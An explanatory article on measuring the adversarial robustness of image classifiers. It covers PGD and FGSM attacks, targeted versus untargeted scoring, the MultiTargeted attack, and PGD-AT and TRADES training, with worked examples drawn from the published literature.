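# Adversarial training benchmarks and the PGD-AT baseline under targeted and untargeted attacks

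## How robustness to adversarial examples is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. In adversarial training, the defence that has lasted best, developers alter the training images in the same way and teach the model to label them correctly. Its oldest surviving form, PGD-AT (adversarial training with projected gradient descent), dates from 2017. People who propose a new defence usually compare it with PGD-AT by the percentage of test images that each model still labels correctly under attack, although these percentages are often much less comparable than they look.

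In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the best-known adversarial example from a photograph of a panda. They moved its pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a human, but the change switched the classification by GoogLeNet, a classifier for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection, from "panda" to "gibbon".

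Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to many small pixel changes adding up to a large change in a network's output. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε·m·n. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so changing each by 0.007 in this way raises the score by about 1,054 times the average weight. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but they argued that it behaves enough like one over such small changes.

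### The threat model and the two accuracies

Measuring robustness requires limits on what the attacker can do, because an attacker who could replace a panda image with a photograph of a gibbon would always succeed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) therefore says that every proposed defence should come with a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, the changes the attacker may make, and what the attacker knows. It recommends assuming the most knowledgeable attacker, one with full access to the model and its parameters (the "white-box" setting), because a defender cannot count on keeping the method secret.

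For images, the limit on changes is nearly always a perturbation budget, ε. The perturbation δ is the list of changes to the pixel values of an image x. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of δ (the square root of the sum of squared changes) may not exceed ε, so an attacker can concentrate the changes in a few pixels or spread them over many. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers don't face this constraint, but defend the convention by arguing that a model that fails against these small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. However, robustness to small changes does not guarantee robustness to more realistic ones.

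A classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. With three classes and logits of 4 for panda, 2 for gibbon and 1 for lemur, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Leaving the image unchanged counts as an allowed perturbation, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The gap between them is large in a model without a defence. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes an ordinary network trained to 99.2% clean accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A simple one-step attack reduced its accuracy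 to 6.4%.

### Projected gradient descent

Attackers search for a harmful perturbation δ by maximising a smooth surrogate loss, most often the cross-entropy, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class y. The loss rises as p falls. Attackers use a surrogate loss because the error count stays at zero until the label flips, so it gives the search no direction.

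The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD (strictly an ascent, but the name has stuck). The attacker picks a random starting perturbation inside the budget and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Only the sign of each entry matters: the attacker moves the pixel up by a fixed step α where the sign is positive and down by α where it is negative. Then comes the projection, which under ℓ∞ just means clipping any change larger than ε back to ε. In one line:

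δ_new = clip( δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)), −ε, +ε )

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 255, so a value of 252 can rise by at most 3. The attacker repeats the update for a set number of steps and may then restart the search from a new random point. The image counts as broken if any run succeeds.

Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. With these settings, a pixel with an original value of 120 on the 0–255 scale may end anywhere between 112 and 128. If the random start puts it at 127 and the gradient there is positive, the first step takes it to 129, and clipping brings it back to 128. The attacker then computes a new gradient. Because every other pixel has also moved, the sign for this pixel can change. If it is now negative, the next step takes the pixel to 126, which is within range and needs no clipping.

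The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used to make the panda example, is the same procedure with a single step from the original image and α equal to ε. The pixel jumps from 120 straight to 128 or 112. This step is optimal if the loss is linear across the whole budget. If the loss curves, the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the loss eight levels away, and PGD does better because it recomputes the gradient after every two-level step.

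The number of gradient computations grows with the number of steps multiplied by the number of restarts. A run of 100 steps with 20 restarts needs up to 2,000 per image, or 20 million for a test set of 10,000. Some of this computation is unnecessary. The pixel above could alternate between 128 and 126 indefinitely, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) found that whole images often cycle in this way when the model resists the attack. Each step of fixed-step PGD depends only on the current perturbation, so once a perturbation recurs exactly, the steps that followed it will repeat and the attacker can stop. Stopping then doesn't change the measured accuracy, and it saved up to 96% of the computation, depending on the model.

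PGD-AT puts the same search inside training, by fitting the model's parameters to the perturbed images in place of the originals.

### Two goals and three scores

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack pushes the model towards one particular wrong label t, which the attacker has chosen in advance. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets the two forms of FGSM side by side:

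untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t))

In targeted FGSM, the label in the loss changes from the true class y to the target t, and the plus sign becomes a minus because the attacker now wants the loss on that label to be small. PGD makes the same two changes at every step. Changing only the sign makes the image easier to classify, while changing only the label drives the model away from the target, often back towards the right answer. In either case the code runs without an error and returns an accuracy that overstates the model's robustness. The notation can also confuse readers, because *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presents FGSM in its targeted form, with the minus sign.

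The two goals also change the logits differently. In the panda example, the model assigns probabilities of 84% to panda, 11% to gibbon and 4% to lemur. For the untargeted attack, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is −0.16 for panda, +0.11 for gibbon and +0.04 for lemur, so the attack favors raising each wrong class's logit in proportion to its current probability. If the attacker targets lemur instead, the corresponding values are +0.96 for lemur, −0.84 for panda and −0.11 for gibbon. The targeted attack therefore favors lowering the gibbon logit, even though gibbon was the easiest mistake to cause.

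Papers use names like "robustness" for three different scores, and confusing them can change a result by tens of percentage points. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) gives the formulas. Accuracy under an untargeted attack is the share of all test images that the model still labels correctly after an attacker has tried to cause any error. Accuracy under a targeted attack is the share still labeled correctly after an attacker has tried to make the model predict a chosen class, and any wrong label counts as an error, even if it isn't the chosen class. The targeted success rate is the share of images that the model assigns to the chosen class.

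For example, a hypothetical model classifies 8,700 of 10,000 test images correctly. An untargeted attack causes it to misclassify 3,700 of those, which leaves an accuracy of 50%. A targeted attack moves 1,200 of the 8,700 into the target class and another 500 into other wrong classes, so accuracy under the targeted attack is 70%. Of the 1,300 images the model already had wrong, 300 also end up in the target class, so the target success rate is 1,500 out of 10,000, or 15%. An author could accurately describe this model as 50% robust, as 70% robust, or as resisting 85% of attacks.

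| Score | Counts as a loss for the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under untargeted attack | any wrong label | 50% |
| Accuracy under targeted attack | any wrong label, though the attacker aimed at one | 70% |
| Targeted success rate | the chosen label only | 15% |

Dong and colleagues compute the success rate of an untargeted attack only over images the model originally classified correctly. In the example, the rate is 3,700 out of 8,700, or 42.5%. Subtracting it from 100% gives 57.5%, which is not the accuracy under attack, because accuracy is computed over all images.

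### Why every attack gives an upper estimate

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. A single perturbation that causes an error shows that the model is not robust on that image, but an attack that fails to find one does not prove that none exists. Testers cannot check every perturbation because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each of which can take up to 17 whole-number levels when ε is 8, giving up to about 10^3780 candidates. They instead run an attack and report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly, which is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

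Weaker attacks make a model look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues attacked the same adversarially trained models with increasing effort, and measured accuracy fell each time. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. On MNIST, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

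The MNIST table also reports 92.7% accuracy under a targeted attack, lower than the 93.2% under an untargeted attack with the same 40 steps and single run. True robust accuracy cannot be lower under targeted attacks than under untargeted ones, because any image that a targeted attack breaks also counts as an untargeted success. The untargeted search must therefore have missed at least 50 or so images, out of 10,000, that the targeted search broke.

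Putting more computation into an attack lowers a model's measured accuracy by less and less, at least when the gradients are sound. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) attacked the MNIST model that Mądry's group had released as a public challenge. Its listed accuracy was 89.62% under an attack with 100 steps and 50 restarts. Tuning the attack with the same number of steps and restarts lowered accuracy to 89.03%. Using 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts, or up to 1.8 million gradients per image, lowered it to 88.21%.

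Unreliable gradients are a much bigger problem. The gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks to zero as the probability of the correct class approaches one. If a model's logits are far enough apart, the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and PGD, which uses the gradient's sign to update the pixels, leaves them unchanged. This is one form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't lead the attack to them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found it in a published CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. The model's accuracy was 79.67% under a refined form of PGD on the cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under their AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In a separate test, they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's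 predictions, and ordinary PGD started to work.

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and mathematical verification can give a lower bound. The two are occasionally close, as with an MNIST model for which Croce and Hein report 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and a verified minimum of 93.32%. For most models, no useful lower bound is available. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the public leaderboard of the same name, omits lower bounds on the grounds that upper bounds from good attacks are typically much tighter.

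### Datasets and their budgets

Six image datasets account for most published comparisons. The perturbation budgets are mostly conventional rather than derived, and they assume pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is a change of eight brightness levels.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Test images | Usual ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey, 28 × 28 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.3 |
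| CIFAR-10 | objects and animals, 32 × 32 | 10 | 10,000 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | the same format, finer classes | 100 | 10,000 | 8/255 |
| SVHN | digits from house numbers, 32 × 32 | 10 | 26,032 | 8/255 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | reduced ImageNet photographs, 64 × 64 | 200 | 10,000 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | photographs, usually 224 × 224 | 1,000 | 50,000, often sampled | 4/255 (early work: 16/255) |

For ℓ2 attacks, the usual budgets are 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could change one colour value by half its range if all the others stayed the same. The ℓ∞ budgets used on CIFAR-10 allow much smaller changes to any single value.

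MNIST's budget of 0.3 is about ten times as large as 8/255, or 0.031. It is tolerable because the digits are almost pure black and white, and a reader can still make out a stroke that has faded by a third. The budget can't usefully go much higher. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker with a budget over 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, so any accuracy above chance at that budget is evidence of a weak attack.

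Older ImageNet evaluations with a perturbation budget of 16/255 usually used a targeted attack towards one wrong class drawn at random, which is easier to defend against than an untargeted attack. A random draw picks the most vulnerable wrong class one time in nine when there are ten classes, but only one time in 999 when there are a thousand. A score from that period can therefore combine a budget four times the present one with a much easier test, and nobody can calculate the equivalent modern score from it.

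The choice of perturbation budget, ε, can change which model ranks higher, even on one dataset with one attack. Dong and colleagues compared PGD-AT with TRADES, a later variant that penalises differences between a model's predictions on clean and perturbed images. On CIFAR-10 under white-box attack, TRADES had higher accuracy than PGD-AT at ε = 0.05 but lower accuracy at ε = 0.15. They therefore recommend plotting accuracy against ε, though most papers still report a single number.

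### Sampling error

A robustness score has sampling error because the test set is only a sample. If the model correctly classifies a share a of n images under attack, the standard error is √(a(1−a)/n). At 50% accuracy, this is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 images and 1.6 points for 1,000. Using 1,000 images is common on ImageNet, where attacks take a lot of compute, and both Dong and colleagues and Croce and Hein did so. With that many images, a 95% interval around 50% runs from about 47% to 53%.

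If two models each have about 50% robust accuracy on separate sets of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference is 0.7 points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is more robust. Researchers normally test both models on the same images, which reduces the standard error. Suppose one model alone withstands the attack on 800 images, the other alone on 700, and they agree on the rest. The lead is again one point, but its standard error is only about 0.4 because the images on which the models agree cancel out. Few papers report the counts needed for this calculation.

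Sampling error does not affect a comparison of two attacks on the same model and test images. If the model classifies 88.4% of 10,000 images correctly under one attack and 88.2% under the other, the weaker attack missed at least 20 images that can be broken. The sampling-error formula also does not account for randomness in training. A second run of the same recipe with another random seed produces a model with a different robust accuracy, and testing the first model on more images cannot show how large the difference would be.

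## Theory: how targeted and untargeted attacks relate

The same model can score very differently under targeted and untargeted attacks, even when the test set is large enough to make sampling error negligible. Part of the difference comes from the attacker's goal and part from how well the attack searches for a perturbation. To separate the two, we first assume a perfect search, which finds a perturbation that achieves the goal whenever one exists within the budget.

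### With a perfect search

Suppose a dataset has C classes and an image belongs to class y. An untargeted attack succeeds when it finds an allowed perturbation that makes the model output some class t ≠ y. This perturbation is also a successful targeted attack towards t. Conversely, every successful targeted attack towards a wrong class is a successful untargeted attack. An image therefore resists untargeted attacks exactly when it resists targeted attacks towards all C − 1 wrong classes. This holds even for images that the model misclassifies without an attack, because leaving such an image unchanged counts as a successful targeted attack towards the class the model already outputs.

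Now suppose the attacker tries only one wrong class, drawn at random. Let k be the number of wrong classes that the attacker could reach from the image. The draw picks a reachable class with probability k/(C − 1). If k is zero, no allowed perturbation causes an error, so the model still classifies the image correctly. A random-target attack can therefore cause errors only on images that a perfect untargeted attack would also break, so accuracy under one random target is never below untargeted robust accuracy.

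However, accuracy measured with randomly drawn targets can be far above true robust accuracy. Suppose that 50 of 100 test images are fully robust and that an attacker can move each of the others into exactly one wrong class, so true robust accuracy is 50%. With ten classes, the draw picks the vulnerable class one time in nine, so the attacker reaches the target for about 5.6 images on average, and measured accuracy is about 94%. With 1,000 classes, the average falls to 0.05 images and measured accuracy rises to about 99.95%. In about 19 of 20 runs of the whole test, the attacker would not reach a single target.

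The distortion shrinks as the vulnerable images become vulnerable in more directions:

| Wrong classes reachable from each of the 50 vulnerable images | Targets reached, 10 classes | Targets reached, 1,000 classes | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 3 | 16.7 | 0.15 | 50% |
| 9 | 50 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 999 | not possible | 50 | 50% |

By the same counting, a random-target result only loosely bounds untargeted robustness. If the attacker reaches the random target on a share q of images, an untargeted attacker could break between q and (C − 1)·q of them, where C is the number of classes. The share is q if every vulnerable image can be pushed into any wrong class, and (C − 1)·q if each can be pushed into only one. With ten classes and q = 5%, the range is 5% to 45%. With 1,000 classes and q = 0.1%, it is 0.1% to 99.9%.

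The accuracies in the example rest on the assumption that an image keeps its correct label when an attack misses its target. Real attacks often cause accidental errors. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), one competing team reports that its targeted images almost never reached the target on a model they had not been built for, but still lowered that model's accuracy. Such errors bring accuracy under a random target closer to the untargeted figure, but can't push it below. They are probably rarer when only one wrong class is reachable, because an attack aimed at another class would have to land in that single class by accident, and the usual targeted loss pushes that class's logit down along with the rest.

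Whether an attack is targeted or untargeted hardly matters for a model with almost no robustness. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked an ImageNet model trained with a defence that had been reported to work well against random targets. Their targeted attack moved 98.6% of images into the randomly chosen target class and left 0.6% correctly classified, so about 0.8% ended up in some other wrong class. Their untargeted attack left 0.1% correctly classified. Attacks could move nearly every image into nearly any class, as in the bottom row of the table. A random-target test overstates robustness most for moderately robust models, where attacks can move most images into some wrong classes but not into most of them.

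### Which attack is "stronger"

Papers contradict each other on whether targeted or untargeted attacks are stronger. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful than targeted attacks" and leave them out of the paper. Kurakin and colleagues write that "targeted attacks are much weaker than non-targeted". Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, presents these as conflicting findings and runs an experiment to decide between them.

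The two statements don't conflict, because they rank attacks by different criteria. Carlini and Wagner ranked them by what the attacker is able to do. An attacker who can get a panda classified as any class named in advance can also get it misclassified, but the reverse doesn't follow. Kurakin and colleagues ranked attacks by how often they succeed, and targeted attacks succeed less often because they are harder. The order is reversed for defences. Since reaching a chosen class is harder for the attacker, a defence that prevents only this achieves less than one that prevents every error. Engstrom and colleagues make both points, describing attacks that can reach a target as stronger and defences that withstand only targeted attacks as weaker.

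The second statement is also narrower than it sounds. Kurakin and colleagues were reporting on a contest that Google Brain organised in 2017, in which attackers could neither access nor query the defences. They had to build adversarial images on their own models and hope these would also fool the defences. An untargeted attack scored a point for any wrong label, and a targeted attack scored only if the defence output the chosen label. The same team won both tracks, scoring 0.78 out of 1 with its untargeted attack and 0.40 with its targeted one. Much of that gap probably arose because targeted images transfer poorly between models. A team that placed third in the targeted track found that targeted attacks generally succeeded on a model it had full access to, even an adversarially trained one, but almost never hit the target on a different model.

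Lindqvist also reports that Kurakin and colleagues found even "worst-case" targeted attacks to be much weaker. They used Carlini and Wagner's definition of the worst case, which is the target class that is hardest to reach. This is unrelated to the contest's worst score, which was an attack's success rate against the single defence that resisted it best. Every targeted attack had a worst score of zero.

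Lindqvist's experiment compared the accuracy of undefended classifiers under random-target and untargeted versions of the same attacks. On CIFAR-10, PGD left 44.9% accuracy with random targets and 10.9% without. Untargeted attacks should leave lower accuracy because any wrong class counts as a success, at least when both searches work well. The results for Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack look less trustworthy. Its untargeted version cut accuracy from 84.3% to 8.5%, but its targeted version left 84.0%, and a variant that aims for more confident errors left 85.7%, higher than the accuracy on clean images. Carlini and Wagner report that their targeted attacks succeeded every time on undefended networks. An attack that raises a model's accuracy most likely contains a mistake, perhaps a wrong sign or label in the loss, and such a result is weak evidence about targeted attacks in general.

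Carlini and Wagner measured untargeted robustness, although they said they did not consider it. They ran their attacks towards a random wrong class, towards every wrong class while keeping the easiest, and towards every wrong class while keeping the hardest. The second is an untargeted test by the argument above, and a footnote in their paper describes an untargeted attack as a quicker and often less accurate substitute for it. On ImageNet they tried 100 random classes instead of all 999 to save time. In the example with one reachable class per vulnerable image, 100 random classes would include the reachable one about a tenth of the time, so the attack would break about 5 of the 50 vulnerable images.

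### Why several targeted runs can beat one untargeted run

With a perfect search, a single untargeted attack would break the same images as targeted attacks towards every wrong class, so the targeted attacks would be redundant. Real searches follow gradients and can get stuck, so Carlini and colleagues advise trying both kinds. Lowering the model's confidence in the correct class is not the exact inverse of raising its confidence in another, so one kind may succeed where the other fails.

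In the panda example, the search can get stuck because the untargeted attack favours raising the gibbon logit rather than the lemur logit. Suppose no perturbation within the budget can raise the gibbon logit above the panda logit, but one in a different direction can raise the lemur logit above it. The attack may then use all its steps trying to raise the gibbon logit.

Gowal and colleagues reduce the problem to an input with a single value and a linear classifier with three classes. Their untargeted attack maximises the margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one and is positive exactly when the model is wrong. To put illustrative numbers on their example, let the perturbation u range from −1 to 1, and let the two wrong logits, measured relative to the correct one, be:

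gibbon − panda = −0.6 + 0.4u

lemur − panda = −0.6 − 0.8u

When u is positive, gibbon is ahead of lemur and the margin loss increases with u. A search that starts there ends at u = 1 and fails, because gibbon is still 0.2 short of panda. A search that starts at a negative u ends at u = −1, where lemur beats panda by 0.2. Half of all random starts therefore fail, and an attack with two restarts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. If the attacker targets gibbon in one run and lemur in the other, the lemur run moves left from any starting point, so the attack always succeeds.

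In a more extreme version of the example, two restarts of the untargeted attack succeed only 25% of the time, which implies that about 13% of starting points lead to the error. More restarts help, but slowly, and 20 restarts would still fail about 6% of the time.

### The MultiTargeted attack

Gowal and colleagues turned this observation into an attack called MultiTargeted. It is an untargeted attack, in that any error counts, but each run aims at a different class. With z_t for the logit of class t, it works as follows:

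1. Pick the next wrong class t from the list of all classes except the correct class y.
2. Start from a random perturbation inside the budget.
3. Take a fixed number of gradient steps that increase z_t − z_y, projecting back into the budget after each one.
4. Check the model's label after each step, and count any wrong label as a success, whether or not it is t.
5. Go on to the next class, and start the list again if any restarts remain.

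The surrogate loss here, z_t − z_y, differs from the cross-entropy used in an ordinary targeted attack. With lemur as the target, cross-entropy would also push down the logit for gibbon, but z_t − z_y doesn't depend on that logit. This is sensible because the attacker doesn't mind if the model predicts gibbon. Once z_t exceeds z_y, the model cannot predict y, even if a third class has the highest logit.

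*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) describes the attack as one targeted run per class, after which the tester keeps the image that does best on the untargeted loss. The paper reports that its strongest model had 61.10% accuracy under untargeted PGD and 56.30% under this attack.

Targeting each wrong class once takes nine runs with ten classes but 999 runs with 1,000 classes. For a fair comparison, Gowal and colleagues gave both attacks the same number of gradient computations, comparing 20 restarts for each of nine targets with 180 restarts of untargeted PGD. To limit computation when there are many classes, the attacker can target only the wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. Croce and Hein do this in AutoAttack, where the targeted components use the top nine. The restricted attack may fail where the full one would succeed, because the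 only class the attacker could have reached may be outside the list.

### Random linear classifiers

Gowal and colleagues measured how often untargeted search fails in the simple setting by generating a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input value, drawing weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1. The clean input was zero, the budget was one, and the class with the highest logit at zero counted as correct. Among the classifiers for which some allowed perturbation causes an error, untargeted PGD with two restarts found such a perturbation for 96.16%, and MultiTargeted with two restarts found one for all of them.

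Untargeted PGD failed only when exactly one wrong class was reachable, and it succeeded in 92.39% of those cases. It never failed with two reachable classes because if they lie in opposite directions, moving to either end of the budget causes an error, and if they lie in the same direction, both logits rise that way, so nothing steers the search in the wrong direction. The two percentages also imply that about half of the breakable cases had just one reachable class.

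With more classes, too, untargeted PGD did worse as the number of reachable classes fell, even though it had C − 1 restarts. Gowal and colleagues point out that good classifiers typically have few reachable classes. Benchmarks that use an untargeted attack would therefore overstate the robustness of strong models more than that of weak ones. Random-target evaluation has the same bias, but it misses the reachable class because it never targets that class, whereas the untargeted search may move toward the wrong one.

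### The theorem and its limits

Gowal and colleagues proved that MultiTargeted always finds a worst-case perturbation if three conditions hold. The model's logits must be linear functions of the input everywhere in the budget. The set of allowed inputs must be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed inputs stays in the set. The attacker needs at least C − 1 restarts, one for each wrong class. The usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets are convex, and remain so when pixel values are restricted to their normal range.

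An attacker wants to maximize the margin z_t − z_y over all allowed inputs and all wrong classes t. The two maxima can be taken in either order, so the attacker can find the best input for each class and then compare the classes. This is the earlier argument about targeted and untargeted success, applied to margins. In a linear model, z_t − z_y is linear for a fixed class, and every local maximum of a linear function on a convex set is global. Gradient ascent with suitable steps therefore reaches the maximum from any starting point. The best result over all C − 1 wrong classes is the worst-case perturbation.

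Because z_t − z_y is linear, one FGSM step per target class is enough under an ℓ∞ budget, so checking whether the image is robust takes C − 1 gradients.

Untargeted PGD has no such guarantee on the same model. The margin loss is the maximum of several linear functions, so it has a valley between separate peaks at the edges of the budget, and the starting point determines which peak the search climbs. Cross-entropy has the same problem. Restarts make finding the highest peak more likely but don't guarantee it.

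The proof does not cover deep networks, because they are not linear. Their last layer usually is, so Gowal and colleagues consider the set of outputs that the attacker can produce from all allowed inputs. If this set is convex, they argue, the theorem's reasoning still applies. But a deep network can map a convex set of inputs to a set of outputs that is not convex. A targeted attack on the right class can then get stuck at a local maximum that is not the global one, just as an untargeted attack can.

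They also constructed counterexamples with a linear model and two input values, but a non-convex set of allowed inputs. In one, untargeted PGD reaches the worst-case perturbation from a larger region of starting points than MultiTargeted does. Shifting the image slightly reverses the result. These counterexamples are illustrative and don't measure real networks, but they rule out a general theorem that MultiTargeted is the better attack.

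Whether MultiTargeted beats untargeted PGD on a particular model therefore depends on how close to linear the model is within the perturbation budget. Gowal and colleagues tested this by collecting gradients of the logits at a hundred random points around each of ten test images. In a linear model, each logit's gradient would be the same at every point. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models were close to linear by this measure, and MultiTargeted beat untargeted PGD on them. The MNIST model that Mądry's group had released was not close to linear, and untargeted PGD did slightly better on it for the same computation. MultiTargeted did better on a smaller MNIST model that was closer to linear. Croce and Hein also found MNIST to be the exception when they compared targeted and untargeted versions of their own attacks.

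A better untargeted search can apparently recover most of the advantage of targeted runs. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity changed how the untargeted version of APGD, the self-tuning form of PGD in AutoAttack, starts its search. Their version uses cross-entropy first, before a later stage, and they report that it is almost as effective as the targeted version while needing little computation. If that holds up, targeted runs do better on today's models mostly because of where the search begins and which loss it follows.

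## Training experiments: PGD-AT as the baseline

A model's accuracy under attack also depends on how its developers trained it. Three published CIFAR-10 models trained with PGD-AT and the same perturbation budget have accuracies of 44%, 49% and 53% under AutoAttack. A new defence may therefore score five points higher than a PGD-AT baseline only because the baseline was poorly trained.

### The min-max objective

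Ordinary training searches for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside this average:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an untargeted attack on image x, and the outer minimisation changes the parameters to lower the loss the attack reaches. If the whole expression is close to zero, almost no allowed perturbation can cause an error on the training images, whichever attack produces it. A low value does not guarantee the same robustness on new images.

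Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so PGD-AT approximates it. With the original CIFAR-10 settings, one training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 training images with their labels.
2. Give each image a random perturbation within ε = 8, then take seven PGD steps of size 2 against the current model, keeping its weights fixed.
3. Put the perturbed images in place of the originals and compute their average cross-entropy with the true labels.
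4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

The clean images do not directly affect the update. The weights change after every batch, so the trainer must attack each image again on every pass through the data. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD within a batch, since each image gets a new random starting point on the next pass.

Step 4 treats the perturbations as constants, although they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the perturbation is the true maximiser and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly, because PGD finds only approximate maximisers and common network layers have kinks. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, even though the perturbations lay far apart.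 They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. This was roughly right for their CIFAR-10 model, since later attacks lowered its accuracy by only a few percentage points.

Training with a one-step attack would take much less compute, but it failed at large perturbation budgets. Networks trained on FGSM images overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD.

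The objective also suggests one reason adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Suppose one pixel is on average 0.02 brighter in pandas than in gibbons, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model trained normally will make some use of this pixel. But with a budget of 0.031, an attacker can darken it in every panda and brighten it in every gibbon by more than the difference, so the pixel becomes evidence for the wrong class. PGD-AT therefore pushes the model to ignore features that are predictive but weak.

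### Original results and cost

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a residual network (ResNet) with layers ten times the usual width. Its clean accuracy was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD-AT. On MNIST, they trained a small network with two convolutional layers with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01, which lowered clean accuracy only from 99.2% to 98.8%. Under the strongest attacks they tried, the PGD-AT models kept about 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 89% on MNIST.

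These results required networks that were large for the task. When Mądry and colleagues applied PGD-AT to very small networks, the networks learned to output the same class for every image, even though ordinary training could make them accurate.

Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, which is about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. The CIFAR-10 recipe uses seven attack steps for each update, so it takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training on the same number of images. The MNIST recipe takes about 41 times as much. Researchers now usually train with ten steps on CIFAR-10, which raises the multiple from eight to 11.

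### Why new defences are compared with it

Mądry and colleagues released their code and invited other researchers to attack their MNIST and CIFAR-10 models in public challenges. PGD-AT survived this scrutiny, while stronger attacks broke many of its competitors. In 2020, Croce and Hein described adversarial training as one of the few approaches that nobody had defeated. They tested 25 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, and 15 had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than the model from Mądry's group. Several of those 15 came from papers claiming state-of-the-art robustness.

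The most robust models in that evaluation were variations on adversarial training. The min-max objective is easy to vary because a researcher can change the attack, the loss or the data and keep the rest fixed. For example, *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and colleagues, 2020) replaces the single worst perturbation with a probability distribution over perturbations. It adds a term that favors spread-out distributions, since otherwise the distribution would collapse onto one perturbation and the method would reduce to ordinary adversarial training. The obvious control experiment for such a variation is to train the same model without the change.

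### TRADES

The best-known variant is TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2019 in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. PGD-AT trains only on perturbed images. TRADES uses the clean image to teach the right label and the perturbed image to teach stability:

loss = L(θ, x, y) + β · max over allowed δ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the vector of probabilities that the model assigns to the classes, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of p(x) · log( p(x) / p(x + δ) ). It is zero when p(x) and p(x + δ) are equal and grows as they differ more. The attack inside TRADES maximises this divergence instead of the cross-entropy, so it does not use the label.

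Suppose that in the panda example the worst perturbation changes the probabilities of panda, gibbon and lemur from 84%, 11% and 4% to 50%, 40% and 10%. The PGD-AT loss is −log 0.50, or 0.69. The TRADES loss is −log 0.84, or 0.17, plus β times a divergence of 0.26. With β = 6, a common choice on CIFAR-10, the total is about 1.74, and nine-tenths of it comes from the change in the probabilities.

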